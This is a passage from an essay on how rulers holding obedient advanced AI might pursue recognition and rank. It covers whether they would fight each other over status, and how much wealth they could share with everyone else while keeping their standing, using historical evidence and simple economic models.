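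A ruler who writes bad poems could have his AI teach him to write better ones, and people who enjoyed those would be recognising a real achievement. He could also have it hide better poets and hostile reviews from everyone. Or he could have it change people's brains so that they loved whatever he wrote. These last readers would be sincere, so they would pass a lie detector test and Wintrobe's dilemma would not arise.

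Herd considers a ruler who has his AI make everybody think highly of him. He thinks this need not be very harmful in itself, but it seems out of line with the human drive for approval, and enforced adulation loses much of its appeal. He expects most people to prefer being a great hero to being a great villain if both are equally easy. The simplest way for a ruler with such an AI to win good opinions would be to give people what they want.

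There is good reason to agree with Herd that engineered admiration would not be recognition. If readers would love any poem, the poet learns nothing about his poems from their applause, only that the AI has worked. Hegel writes that in recognition "action from one side only would be useless", because the other person has to do his part himself. The ruler's readers would not be doing their part, because their admiration would in effect be his own act.

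However, nobody chooses all the causes of their opinions. Parents bring up children to love them and schools teach pupils to admire national heroes, and we don't usually dismiss that love or admiration as fake. The difference is that a daughter can later decide her father is a bully. A fair test of engineered admiration is therefore whether people would stop admiring the ruler if he gave them good reason to.

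Some engineering could partly pass that test. An AI might make readers a little kinder about most of the ruler's poems while leaving them able to dislike the worst ones. He could then enjoy their judgments as a student enjoys a high mark without asking how generous the examiner was. Each small adjustment would be easy to excuse, and he might never have to decide to make the whole world adore him.

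He may also not care about the difference. Someone who wants to feel admired, and isn't interested in deserving it, could be happy with altered readers, especially if he had the AI remove his memory of ordering the change. The objection from Hegel shows that such a ruler would lack recognition, but not that he would miss it. Herd expects enforced adulation to lose its appeal, which is plausible for a reflective person, but nobody has ever been able to order sincere admiration, so we have no record of how people respond to it.

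Herd seems to understate the harm. The slaves Patterson describes had lost almost everything else, but they could still judge their masters. People whose admiration was immune to evidence would lose that ability too, and no one would be left to tell the ruler that he had done something terrible.

### Whom would he set free?

If the argument is sound, a ruler who dominates everybody gets no recognition, but he may do nothing about it. He would free his subjects for this reason only if he wanted recognition more than command, wanted it from them in particular, and understood why he wasn't getting it. Hiero knew what was wrong but stayed on the throne. The Caribbean planters gave up on honour or sailed to Europe, without freeing their slaves.

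A ruler could also get recognition without freeing everyone. If he wanted honest readers for his poems, he could free a thousand good judges and leave everyone else unfree. Both the argument and the history therefore fit a free circle above an unfree mass better than general freedom. Patterson's evidence suggests only that the circle would have to be larger than the ruling group. Free societies had audiences of many thousands, Banda had almost none, and we don't know what size in between would be enough. A ruler who kept his circle too small might end up merely unhappy, as Kojève's master does.

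The ruler might not respect people he had freed. The psychiatrist Frantz Fanon observed that the black slave was set free by his master without a fight, and he quoted Hegel's view that someone who has never staked his life can't win full recognition as an independent person. A ruler who shared this view might still think that the people he freed owed their independence to him. But people can earn respect without a fight. A freed tutor, for example, might earn his former master's respect by telling him that his verses were dreadful.

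The tutor would have to be safe when he said so, because if the ruler could send him back to the unfree mass, his praise would be worth no more than before. Everyone still outside the circle would also have a reason to flatter their way in. Patterson argues that masters found the promise of freedom a stronger motive for slaves than any whip, and a ruler who used that promise would never know which of his new friends meant what they said. To get recognition he could trust, he would have to permanently give up his power over some people. An AI that always did what he wanted could not make that permanent, because he could change his mind and order it to bring them back under his control.

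## Would a ruling group fight over rank despite abundance?

Each of Banda's masters apparently wanted the others to look up to him, but none of them would. The members of a ruling group could end up in the same position, with armies of machines to fight with. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes named three principal causes of quarrel: competition, distrust (which he called "diffidence") and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, and distrust makes them attack for safety. Glory makes them attack for reputation, sometimes over as little as a smile or a difference of opinion.

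Abundance should remove most of the motive to fight for gain. A ruler who can have anything that machines can make has little reason to rob another, unless he wants something physically scarce or values each additional gain as much as the last. But abundance doesn't remove distrust, because a richer rival can build more weapons, or the desire for glory, because two rulers can't both be first. Fear might fade if rulers found a way to be safe from one another, so it helps to know how much of the fighting among powerful people has come from fear and how much from a concern for rank.

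### Who overthrows dictators?

Dictators have usually had more to fear from their colleagues than from crowds. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik collected data on authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left through a constitutional process such as a vote or hereditary succession. He could establish what happened to 303 of them.

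| How they lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed them | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders here include members of the government, the security forces and the leader's inner circle. Obedient AI would remove the threat from many of them, because a general couldn't turn obedient machines against whoever controls them. But if a group controlled the machines jointly, its members could still threaten one another.

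These figures don't show why the insiders acted, since one person may well join a coup for the glory of being president and another to avoid being shot. Svolik's explanation depends more on distrust than on the desire for glory. No independent authority can enforce a deal between a dictator and his allies, and violence is always available as a last resort. The dictator is tempted to take more power at his allies' expense, and they can deter him only by threatening to replace him.

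Svolik also describes "established" autocrats, who have gathered so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi. Their ministers may have been as ambitious as anyone else's, but they had no realistic chance of acting on their ambition.

### Wars for standing

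*Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) reports that scholars agree leaders are often concerned about their status, and sometimes obsessed with it. The evidence that this concern causes wars is more mixed. Early studies tested whether countries fight when they have less status than they deserve, and got inconsistent results. *Status Deficits and War* (Renshon, 2016) revived the idea with a theory of when countries become dissatisfied with their status, and argued that conflict can be an effective way to raise it. A country's rank depends on what others believe about it, and beating a higher-ranked country is a dramatic way to change those beliefs.

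*The Past and Future of War* goes much further, arguing that the quest for standing is the main source of war and that security and wealth are secondary. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow attributes about three-fifths of the wars since 1648 to standing and less than a fifth to security. Such counts require someone to judge which motive was dominant in each war, and leaders' statements rarely make this clear. In 1914 Tsar Nicholas II told Russians that they had to protect their country's honour, dignity and safety, and its position among the great powers. A researcher could reasonably classify that appeal under standing or security.

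Dafoe and colleagues consider it largely futile to argue about whether leaders want status for itself or for its benefits. High status brings deference, and a reputation for never backing down discourages attacks, so a leader with purely practical aims would defend both. Such a leader can even end up in a ruinous war because of having made a believable threat. The distinction may not matter much for explaining past wars, but it matters a great deal here because security would remove only the practical motive. We can't learn from past wars how many rulers would still want status for itself.

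Research on status among countries may tell us more about whom a ruler would compete with. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that a country compares itself with its peers, so China is more likely to compare itself with the United States than with Belize. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Renshon's work, the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart concludes that Germany's pursuit of status before the First World War was aimed almost entirely at Britain and France. Members of a ruling group would then probably compare themselves mainly with one another. Their subjects might be glad to be left out of this rivalry, but it would be between people who control the weapons.

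Long lives might make fights over rank worse. Dafoe argues that leaders care more about their reputations early in their time in office, partly because they have longer to benefit from them. A ruler who expected to live ten thousand years could have good reason to avenge even a small insult in his first century.

### A court with little to do

The nobles at Versailles lived more like people in a post-scarcity world than most politicians do. They lacked little by the standards of their time, but *The Court Society* (1969), by the sociologist Norbert Elias, describes their constant struggles over precedence. Etiquette reserved each small service to the king or queen for someone of a particular rank. Elias retells a story in which Marie Antoinette stood undressed one morning while her ladies passed her chemise back and forth, because women of higher rank kept arriving and each had a better claim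 to hand it to her.

Elias thought nobles competed for rank at court for reasons beyond simple vanity. A noble's place in the ceremony showed how much favour he enjoyed, and the king's favour could bring pensions and offices. Many nobles needed the money because they had gone into debt to live as their rank required. Abundance would remove that motive. But Elias also thought nobles' sense of who they were depended on their standing at court, so anyone who withdrew would stop counting in the only society that mattered to him. People who found the etiquette tedious still objected when the queen tried to relax it, because they would have lost privileges that set them above others.

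These rivals quarrelled over a chemise and did not go to war, partly because the king was much stronger than any of them. Louis XIV encouraged their rivalry, since nobles competing with one another were less likely to unite against him. Versailles is therefore good evidence that comfortable people still struggle over rank, but not that they will kill for it. A ruling group of equals would have no king to keep the peace.

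### Why fight when you can share?

War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so it is puzzling that they ever fight. The political scientist James Fearon set out this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two countries both claim land worth $100 million, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each $20 million. Fighting is worth $30 million to each side, so both would do at least as well under any division that gave each $30 million or more.

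Fearon gives three reasons why two sides may fail to agree on a bargain. They may not know each other's strength, and both have a reason to exaggerate their own. They may not trust each other to keep the bargain. Or the thing they want may be impossible to divide. He thought this last reason the least convincing, because a country that goes without the prize can usually accept money or another concession instead.

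But first place can't be divided, and money may not make up for losing it when both rivals are already very rich. Suppose two rulers, Konrad and Marta, each have wealth of w billion dollars, and get satisfaction from it of

u(w) = w / (1 + w)

which can never exceed 1. Whoever is first gets an extra R. Konrad is first at the moment. If Marta fights him for it, she wins with probability p, and fighting costs her c units of satisfaction whether she wins or not. On average she gains

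pR − c

so she fights if pR is greater than c. Let R be 0.2, p be a half and c be 0.06. Fighting then gains her 0.04, and Konrad has to pay her enough to raise her satisfaction by that much if he wants peace. A fight would cost him 0.16 on average, because he would have an even chance of losing first place and would also bear the cost of fighting. He will therefore give up no more than 0.16 to avoid one.

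| Wealth of each ruler | Payment Marta would accept | Would Konrad pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $174 million | Yes |
| $5 billion | $1.9 billion | Yes |
| $10 billion | $8.6 billion | No, he would rather fight |
| $100 billion | No sum is enough | |

When each has $100 billion, Marta is already within 0.01 of the most satisfaction money can give her, so no payment could add 0.04. Abundance has removed the easiest way to console her for being second, although it hasn't made her care more about being first.

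Whether she would fight depends heavily on what she could lose. If a fight only destroyed wealth, she would hardly notice the loss once she was rich enough, and she might fight over a very small R. If the loser died, she would have an even chance of losing a life worth almost 1 to her, so c would be about 0.5, five times pR. She would then fight only if being first mattered more to her than everything else her wealth could give her. The richest rulers would lose the most by dying, so they should be very reluctant to start a war that might kill them. They might be much less reluctant if their machines did the fighting and they expected to survive a defeat in comfort.

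### Taking turns at being first

Konrad and Marta could toss a coin for first place. Each would gain 0.1 on average, compared with 0.04 from fighting. If Marta were weaker and had only a 30% chance of winning a war, a lottery could give her the same chance of first place without the damage of fighting. But once Konrad had won the coin toss, fighting would again be worth 0.04 to Marta, so the lottery works only if something makes her accept the result.

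Taking turns gives the ruler in second place a reason to wait. Rome's two consuls took monthly turns having the fasces, the bundles of rods that stood for their authority, carried before them. But whoever is first may use the position to avoid giving it up.

Rivals can also agree to rank equally. At the Potsdam conference in 1945, Truman, Churchill and Stalin couldn't agree on who should enter the room first, so they went in at the same moment through separate doors. This satisfies people who hate having a superior, but not people who hate having an equal. The Roman poet Lucan described Caesar as the first kind of person and Pompey as the second, and their rivalry ended in civil war.

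Each ruler could also be first at something different. Marta might become the greatest patron of music while Konrad explores more of space than anyone else, and both get R if each thinks their own achievement matters more. But Dafoe and colleagues warn that conflict can arise when it is unclear who ranks above whom, for example because people can be ranked in several ways. Two rulers who each believed they were first might get on well until they both wanted the same planet and each expected the other to give way.

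### Could AI enforce the bargain?

Most of these solutions need someone to make sure the rulers keep their promises. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers whether AI could do this. Its main example is a deal between the United States and China, though the reasoning could also apply to individuals. Each side has 10 units of resources and an even chance of winning control of the future. The winner would have 10,000 units and the loser would have 1. If each side values every doubling of resources equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to split the resources evenly would give each side 5,000 units, which is fifty times as much.

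An equal split leaves nobody first, so a desire for rank makes the deal less attractive. But each side would turn it down only if being first was worth as much as having 2,500 times more resources (fifty squared, because the gamble offers only an even chance of coming first). Fighting for first place is more tempting if the winner is expected to leave the loser more. If the winner would keep 9,000 units and leave the loser 1,000, the gamble is as good as a certain 3,000 units, and people would take it if being first was worth as much as a 2.8-fold increase in resources.

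Forethought thinks such a deal is most attractive while the odds are close to even. Once one side is confident of winning outright, it gains little from sharing and has a strong reason to break any agreement it has made. Sanctions and a bad reputation wouldn't deter someone who was about to control everything.

AI might help a deal hold in two main ways. Each side could give an AI the power to retaliate and instruct it to do so even when retaliating would no longer do any good. Or the two sides could jointly build an enforcer stronger than either of them. Human officers running it would be obvious targets for bribery, but an AI running it might be impossible to tamper with and easy for both sides to inspect. The main difficulty is monitoring. One side might secretly develop the technology it needed to break away, and neither could easily check that the other's retaliation system would work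 as promised. The essay offers some hope that a deal could hold, but with considerable uncertainty.

An enforcer of this kind can't be an obedient AI, because it has to refuse Konrad when he orders it to let him cheat. Rulers who wanted a binding agreement would therefore have to build at least one powerful system that none of them could command, and people who had fought for total control might hate the idea. The enforcer would not have to be perfect. In the example where Marta gains 0.04 by fighting, an enforcer that cut her chance of winning from 50% to below 30% would make her accept second place.

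### Threats and first strikes

A technology that makes promises binding can also make threats believable. In its earlier essay on moral trade, Forethought imagines someone who doesn't care about animals threatening to mistreat large numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. A ruler could use the same method to gain the top rank. If Marta loves her people, Konrad can threaten to hurt them unless she publicly acknowledges him as her superior. If Konrad doesn't love his own people, she can't threaten him the same way. Forethought doubts that rivals would necessarily agree on a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last if they did.

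Rulers might also attack because they fear being attacked. Suppose Marta cares nothing for rank, but would lose 1 if defeated and a further 0.06 in any war. Whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time. If she strikes first, she loses 0.36 on average. If she waits and Konrad attacks, she loses 0.76. She should therefore strike if she thinks the chance that he will attack is above about 47%. If striking first wins 90% of the time, that threshold falls to about 17%. If striking first gives no advantage, she should never do it.

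Fear and the desire for glory are hard to separate as motives, because one person's desire for glory can make another afraid. Konrad's reputation for wanting to be first may convince Marta that he will attack. She would then start a war over rank out of fear, though she doesn't want rank herself.

It is unclear whether advanced AI would favour the attacker. Seth Herd expects it would, because AI could quickly invent new weapons and build still better AI, so no balance of power would last. His opponent cousin_it, writing mainly about weapons in the hands of ordinary people, thinks defences improve along with weapons. Both could be right about different weapons, in which case a ruler could still attack with one that defences cannot stop.

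### One ruler or several?

cousin_it thinks that competition between overlords would make matters worse for everyone else. Helping ordinary people uses resources that a ruler could spend on competing, so the rulers who cared least about ordinary people would most likely win. People who worry about concentrated power usually assume instead that two rulers are better than one, because each can restrain the other.

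Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how competition can lead to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than foragers. But farming produced more food from the same land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Assadi argues that similar pressure could shape the future unless there is a world government, strong cooperation between competitors, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. A single ruler would count as a world government in this sense, though most people would not have chosen that outcome either.

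How quickly a generous ruler would fall behind her rivals depends on how much she gives away. Suppose two rulers' fortunes both earn 10% a year, and one gives 1% of her income to ordinary people while the other gives nothing. If they start out equally rich, he is less than 5% richer than she is after fifty years, and about two and a half times as rich after a thousand. A ruler with a vast fortune could therefore make everybody else rich for centuries before her giving put her far behind. It would matter sooner if the rulers were so evenly matched that a 1% difference could decide a war. And if both were afraid enough of losing, neither would give up even 1%.

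Herd agrees that rivals are dangerous and concludes that one secure ruler would be safer than several competing ones. Rivals may feel forced to take drastic action, and he thinks the struggle for power tends to favour bad people and make them worse. He thinks a small cooperative group would be safer still, because an exceptionally cruel person would be less likely to get full control.

That advantage depends on how the group makes decisions. Suppose 5% of the people who might gain power are sadists. A single ruler has a 5% chance of being one. A group of five has a 23% chance of including at least one sadist, but only about a 0.1% chance of having a sadistic majority. Five rulers are therefore much safer than one if they can act only by majority vote, but more dangerous if each controls a separate army and one sadist can do terrible harm without the others' consent. These figures assume that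 the members are chosen independently, but the same struggle for power might select several cruel people.

A larger group might also quarrel more about rank. Dafoe and colleagues cite William Wohlforth's theory that conflicts over status are more likely when there are several great powers, because it is less clear who outranks whom.

A cooperative group might not stay cooperative. Svolik argues that a leader who starts as the first among equals can occasionally take enough power, a little at a time, to become invincible. His allies may not be sure what he is doing, or whether a rebellion would succeed, until it is too late to stop him. Councils with regular meetings and formal rules help by making such attempts easier to see, but they don't provide anyone to enforce the rules. A ruling group could try to solve both problems with an AI that showed every order to all the members and carried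 out only those a majority had approved. The group would have to adopt this system before any member was strong enough to refuse.

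## Can rulers keep their rank while everyone else gains enormously?

Rulers who had agreed not to fight one another would still have to decide how much to leave everyone else. If they wanted only comfort, they could give away nearly everything and be just as comfortable. If they also wanted to rank above other people, how much they could share would depend on what rank meant to them.

### Five ways to want to be above people

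A ruler may want to be first, which means having more than anyone else by any margin. He may want a fixed ratio, say a thousand times as much as anyone else, and be content once he has it. He may want the largest possible gap, in which case no lead will satisfy him. He may want others to lack something, and enjoy his private moon mainly because nobody else has one. Or he may want to command people, and care about money only as a means to that.

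Rulers could rank first in wealth and leave other people almost no poorer. In a world of ten billion people, if ten rulers each owned 20% more than anyone else and everyone else owned the same amount, the rulers would together own just over a billionth of everything. But anyone who saved a little more could overtake a ruler with such a small lead, so he would need either a bigger lead or a rule against passing him.

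### A million, a billion or a trillion times richer

A fixed ratio sounds far more expensive, but it leaves a surprising amount for others. Take ten rulers, ten billion other people, and an economy that produces a million times today's average income per head. Measured in units of today's average income, total income is about 10^16. If each ruler gets R times as much as each other person, and each other person gets y, then

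10Ry + 10^10 y = 10^16

and so

y = 10^16 / (10^10 + 10R)

| Each ruler's income, compared with anyone else's | Share of everything the others keep | Each other person's income, compared with today's average |
|---|---|---|
| A million times | 99.9% | About 999,000 times |
| A billion times | 50% | 500,000 times |
| A trillion times | 0.1% | About 999 times |

Even in the last row, people would have nearly $10 million for every $10,000 that the average person has today. That is about ten doublings of income, compared with about twenty in the first row. If every doubling is worth the same to them, they would get half the benefit with a thousandth of the resources.

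A ruler who wants to be a fixed number of times richer than other people can keep that ratio as the economy grows. If the economy became ten times larger, everyone in the table could be ten times richer and the ratios would stay the same. The others would fall back to today's average only if each ruler insisted on being about a quadrillion times richer than them.

The result depends on there being few rulers. If a thousand people each insisted on being a billion times richer than everyone else, the others would be about 9,900 times richer than today's average instead of 500,000 times. The result also applies only to things that machines can make more of, because rulers with 99.9% of all income could outbid everyone else for every beach on Earth.

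### When no lead is large enough

The sums change completely if Oskar wants the largest possible gap. Say the ten rulers own everything. Giving every other person $1 would cost $10 billion, or $1 billion for each ruler, so Oskar's lead over an ordinary person would shrink by $1,000,000,001. All but $1 of that is money he gave away. He would therefore keep everything, but he would behave almost exactly like a man who wanted as much as possible and didn't care about rank. If other people could get richer without using anything of his, he would pay no more than $1 to stop all of them from gaining $1 each.

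A ruler who wants the largest possible ratio between his wealth and other people's is much more dangerous. If he has $1 trillion and everyone else has $1 million each, a gain of $1 for each of them lowers his ratio by about a millionth. Losing $1 million himself would lower it by the same amount, so he would pay up to $1 million to stop everyone else from gaining that dollar.

If a ruler wants others to lack something, how much they lose depends on what it is. If he only wants to be the one person in purple silk, they can have everything else. If he wants to be the one person who lives for a thousand years, they lose something enormous even if they are very rich. And if he enjoys seeing people go hungry, a millionfold increase in output does not help them. Mild versions of the desire for others to go without seem to be common, since people in Imas's experiments would pay about twice as much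 for a product that others couldn't get.

The result fails in a different way when rulers want to command people, because the table counts only money. People with 999,000 times today's average income could still need Oskar's permission to marry or move house. Growth doesn't satisfy this desire either. If ten rulers divide ten billion people equally, each commands a billion, and a ruler who wants more has to take them from another ruler or have new people created.

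There is some evidence about which form is typical. The Californian pay study found that workers' satisfaction followed their rank more closely than the size of the pay gap in dollars, and Solnick's research suggests that many Americans want to be only just ahead. If the same were true of rulers, they could be generous while giving up little that they value. But the pay study looked at university staff, who may differ from rulers, and one person can have several of these desires at once.

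### A moon for everyone

The table shows what rulers could afford to share, but not whether they would. Some writers think that even a little generosity would be enough. Scott Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that AI will leave them in a "permanent underclass". Alexander thinks a few oligarchs are unlikely to end up owning the future, and expects people to be fine even if they do. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. Alexander writes that the worst case is therefore owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

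He is partly joking, but the arithmetic is sound. If the ten rulers owned everything and gave away 10%, each of the others would be 100,000 times richer than today's average. Giving away 1% would make them 10,000 times richer, and even a millionth would give everyone today's average income. There would also be plenty of moons. Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral Codex Ten, puts the number of stars in our galaxy at 400 billion. If the rulers kept 99% of them, there would still be two stars for every five people.

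A gift like this is worth much less if the giver can take it back. *On Owning Galaxies* attributes the belief that people will soon trade AI shares for moons and galaxies to a lack of imagination about the future. Whoever controls the machines can decide whether to honor a deed to a moon, just as a ruler can decide whether to keep paying a stipend.

Having only a small share also matters more over very long periods. The universe's usable energy is finite as far as anyone knows, and staying alive uses some of it. People with 1% of the energy could live extremely well for now, but they would run out a hundred times sooner than if they had all of it.

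### An urge to lord it over others

In his debate with Herd, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*, cousin_it rejects what he calls the "they will give us 1%" argument. In an earlier comment, also from 2026, which mentions Alexander's moons, he argued that powerful people will be able to indulge an urge to lord it over others as well as an urge to be charitable. He expects a huge difference in power to produce more mistreatment than charity. Some people would live in pleasant zones run by generous rulers, but many would live under someone worse.

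Herd answers that the scraps left for ordinary people would become arbitrarily large. He says even 1% of a fast-growing economy would give them more material wellbeing than anyone has ever had. This seems right about wealth. A ruler could spend 1% of his fortune on charity and 1% on domination, and his subjects might still be far richer than anyone today.

But domination requires people more than money. If machines did the policing, a ruler might need far less than 1% of his fortune to control everyone within his reach. So we can't learn much about how people would live by comparing the two budgets.

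It matters more whether people can leave their ruler. Say each of the ten rulers owns a tenth of everything and governs a billion people. One of them could make all ten billion people 1,000 times richer than today's average by sharing 1% of his fortune with anyone who comes, as long as the other nine let their people leave. But a cruel ruler who doesn't let his people leave could make a billion people miserable.

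Alexander imagines something like the first case. Billionaires become immortal god-kings of separate colony worlds and compete for subjects, probably by offering better living conditions. People can choose among them or stay on Earth. He doesn't explain why a god-king who enjoyed ruling would let his subjects go.

Herd also argues that a ruler who cares only slightly more about people's wellbeing than about making them suffer will have his AI improve their lives. But wanting to dominate people is different from wanting them to suffer. Oskar may sincerely wish his subjects long and healthy lives and still want them to kneel, so his goodwill would improve their health but leave them unfree.

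The charity might also not go to people who are alive now. cousin_it points out that an overlord with plenty to spare for his favourite creatures could make new ones he liked better. Alexander mentions a similar possibility, that the rich could fill the galaxy with their descendants or with people engineered to their specifications. He thinks they would probably treat these people well, and that the poor left on Earth would eventually be a tiny share of humanity.

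### A share or a fixed sum?

The argument about moons assumes that rulers will give away a share of what they own. But they might give only a fixed sum, however rich they became, if they spent the rest on a desire without diminishing returns. Forethought's example of such a desire is wanting to outdo a rival's galactic art.

For example, let each ruler look after a billion people and get satisfaction of

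ln(g) + a/10^12

where g is what he spends on those people and a is what he spends on outdoing another ruler's artworks, both in units of today's average income. A further unit for the people adds 1/g, and a further unit for art adds 1/10^12. He therefore gives until g is 10^12, which makes each of his people 1,000 times richer than today's average. That is 0.1% of his fortune of 10^15. If his fortune then grows another thousandfold, he still gives 10^12, which is now only 0.0001% of it.

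Oskar's people remain very rich, but they stop gaining. He only wants to beat his fellow ruler, so he uses the resources that could have made them richer on a contest that has nothing to do with them. If both rulers build equally fast, they use up the stars without either moving ahead.

Rank is not the only desire that abundance might not satisfy. Forethought mentions people who might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own more and more galaxies as collector's items. It expects people to spend a larger share of their resources on helping others than they do now, but does not think the argument from diminishing returns shows that they will spend most of their resources that way.

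People with linear desires may also end up owning more of the universe. They should be more willing to trade a guaranteed claim near Earth for a larger but riskier one far away, because each extra galaxy is worth as much to them as the last.

### What a crowd can buy and a ruler won't

A more hopeful argument is that even mostly selfish people could agree to spend nearly everything on something they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines a moral public good as something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. The economist Milton Friedman described the problem of funding such goods in 1962. Seeing poverty distressed him, so he benefited from its relief, but he benefited just as much if someone else paid for it.

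In Forethought's simplest example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. They value a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. Acting separately, they all choose simulations, and each benefits from only one galaxy. If they all switch to the shared good, each benefits from a million galaxies, each worth a thousandth as much to them, so they are all a thousand times better off.

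A fuller version of the model gives each person's satisfaction as

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^−12)g

where x is what she spends on basic comforts, y is what she spends on simulations of herself, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. The world has $100 trillion, and everything costs $1 a unit.

| Who owns the $100 trillion | Basic comforts | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
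| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Forethought explains the figures by comparing how much satisfaction one more dollar would add in each use. A woman acting alone spends $400 on comforts, because beyond that another dollar of comforts adds less than the 0.025 she gets from simulations. She spends her other $9,600 on simulations, because a dollar given to the shared good adds only five trillionths. If all ten billion people agree to match one another, each dollar she gives puts $10 billion into the shared good and adds 0.05 to her satisfaction. That is more than a dollar of simulations adds, and more than a dollar of comforts adds once she has spent $100 on them, so she gives the other $9,900 to the shared good. Her total satisfaction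 rises from 260 to 505.

A single ruler can't make such a deal, because there is nobody to match his contribution. If he moves a dollar from simulations to the shared good, the shared good gets only that dollar. With ten rulers, each dollar one of them gave would put ten dollars into the shared good, but he would still value those ten dollars 500 million times less than a dollar of simulations. In this example, people fund the shared good only if more than five billion of them take part. If they valued a dollar for the shared good a thousandth as much as a dollar for their private projects, just over a thousand people would be enough.

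The gain could be even greater if people were spending on rank rather than simulations. If everyone agreed to cut back on display by the same proportion, nobody would lose their place, so they would give up almost nothing for the shared good. A ruler who wants to outdo other rulers could also gain from such an agreement. But if he wants to stay above his subjects, giving them a share of power would take away what he wants.

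### Would people keep the agreement?

Everyone in the model would rather let others pay for the shared good. A contract that needs all ten billion people to sign fails if one person refuses, while one that needs only 90% lets each person hope to be in the other 10%. Forethought even considers that people might alter their own minds to stop caring about the good, so that nobody asks them to pay for it. It concludes that a government able to tax people is probably the best solution.

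An experiment by Mollerstrom and Strulov-Shlain (2021) supports this distinction between giving and taxing. People were less willing to give voluntarily in larger groups, but group size did not affect how they voted on redistribution across the whole group. A large population may therefore vote for generous redistribution even if few of its members would give as generously on their own. Under a ruling group, however, the vote would take effect only if the rulers chose to obey it.

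People may also agree on the wrong things, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively, which Forethought mentions. In another of its examples, a nationalist values benefits to his nation a hundredth as much as his own simulations, and benefits to everyone a ten-thousandth as much. If he has a billion fellow nationalists in a world of ten billion, an agreement with them is worth ten times as much to him as an agreement with the whole world. If they all wanted to rank above other nations, agreeing would help them compete without making them any better at sharing.

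### When one ruler might do better

The case for spreading power is clearest when people have linear desires, but Forethought thinks it probably extends to some kinds of diminishing returns. Suppose 100 people share a fixed sum and have diminishing returns to both private spending and the shared good, so that each person's satisfaction is

√x + 0.1√g

where x is private spending and g is total spending on the shared good. Acting separately, they spend about 0.01% of their resources on the shared good. A single ruler with the same tastes and all the resources spends about 1%, because his private wants are easier to fill than those of 100 people. Acting together, the 100 people spend half. Spreading power without a way to cooperate can therefore be worse than concentrating it, although a ruler is still much less generous than people who can make a deal.

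One ruler can even give more to the shared good than a cooperating crowd would, if his private wants have a definite limit. If each person wants one unit for themselves and has only a slight wish to fund the shared good, a ruler keeps one unit and gives away the rest, while a crowd of ten billion may keep ten billion units first. A desire to be richer than others by a fixed ratio also has a limit, since Oskar has no further use for money once he is a million times richer than everyone else. But he would give away the surplus only if he cared at least slightly about what happened to it.

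People might also spend a fixed share of their wealth on moral goals, whatever those goals cost. Forethought thinks people usually behave this way today, since they rarely give much more after learning that a charity does far more good than they had believed. If the share is fixed, neither cooperation nor the distribution of power changes it. A promise to give 10% is one example, and it would make everyone extremely rich even under one ruler. Today's billionaires give modestly, so 10% looks optimistic, but a much smaller share would still be enough.

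Even a dictator might fund shared goods if he expected others elsewhere in the universe to do the same. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many beings who reason as he does, so his own choice is evidence about what they will choose. He could then expect that countless others will probably match each dollar he gives. Forethought calls this evidential cooperation in large worlds. It could influence a ruler only if he accepts the reasoning, which many people would find very strange.

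### Near things and far things

People with different desires may not have to share the same resources. Forethought imagines one group that wants a good ordinary human future and a smaller one that wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second could have every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

The "stratified utopia" proposal generalises this idea. Resources near Earth would go to everyday values, such as raising children, going to parties and being admired by friends. Distant galaxies would go to cosmic values, such as creating as much happiness as possible. The two kinds of value compete less than they seem to, because people can satisfy everyday values with a small amount of nearby space, while people with cosmic aims want a great deal of space and can wait for it.

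Suppose one group values everything near Earth at nine points and everything far away at one, and another group values them the other way round. If they split both regions in half, each group gets five points, but if they then trade halves so that each has the whole region it prefers, each gets nine.

The trade could work for some desires about rank. A man who wants to be the most admired person in his town can be that without owning a second galaxy. Distance might also make inequality less noticeable. Alexander imagines all the plutocrats living on one exclusive world, so that by the year 10,000 the average person has never met anyone richer or poorer. He adds that anyone could choose to live in a simulated world as its richest inhabitant, although this would not satisfy a ruler who cared whether his inferiors were real.

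But a ruler who wants the largest possible gap will count every galaxy he owns, even those he will never see, so he will want a lot in return for the distant ones. A ruler who wants to command people may gladly give them up, because everyone alive today is near Earth. That trade could give the distant galaxies to people who want to fill them with happiness, but leave him in charge of all of us.

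## Does low standing harm people who lack nothing material?

Suppose a ruler keeps all his subjects rich and healthy but never lets them govern themselves. They would be far better off than most people today, yet living beneath him might still harm them. It might cause stress that damages their health, or it might wrong them even if they felt well. Medical researchers have looked for these health effects among people with secure jobs and among well-fed monkeys. Philosophers disagree about whether low standing is still bad when it causes no suffering.

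### Heart disease in Whitehall

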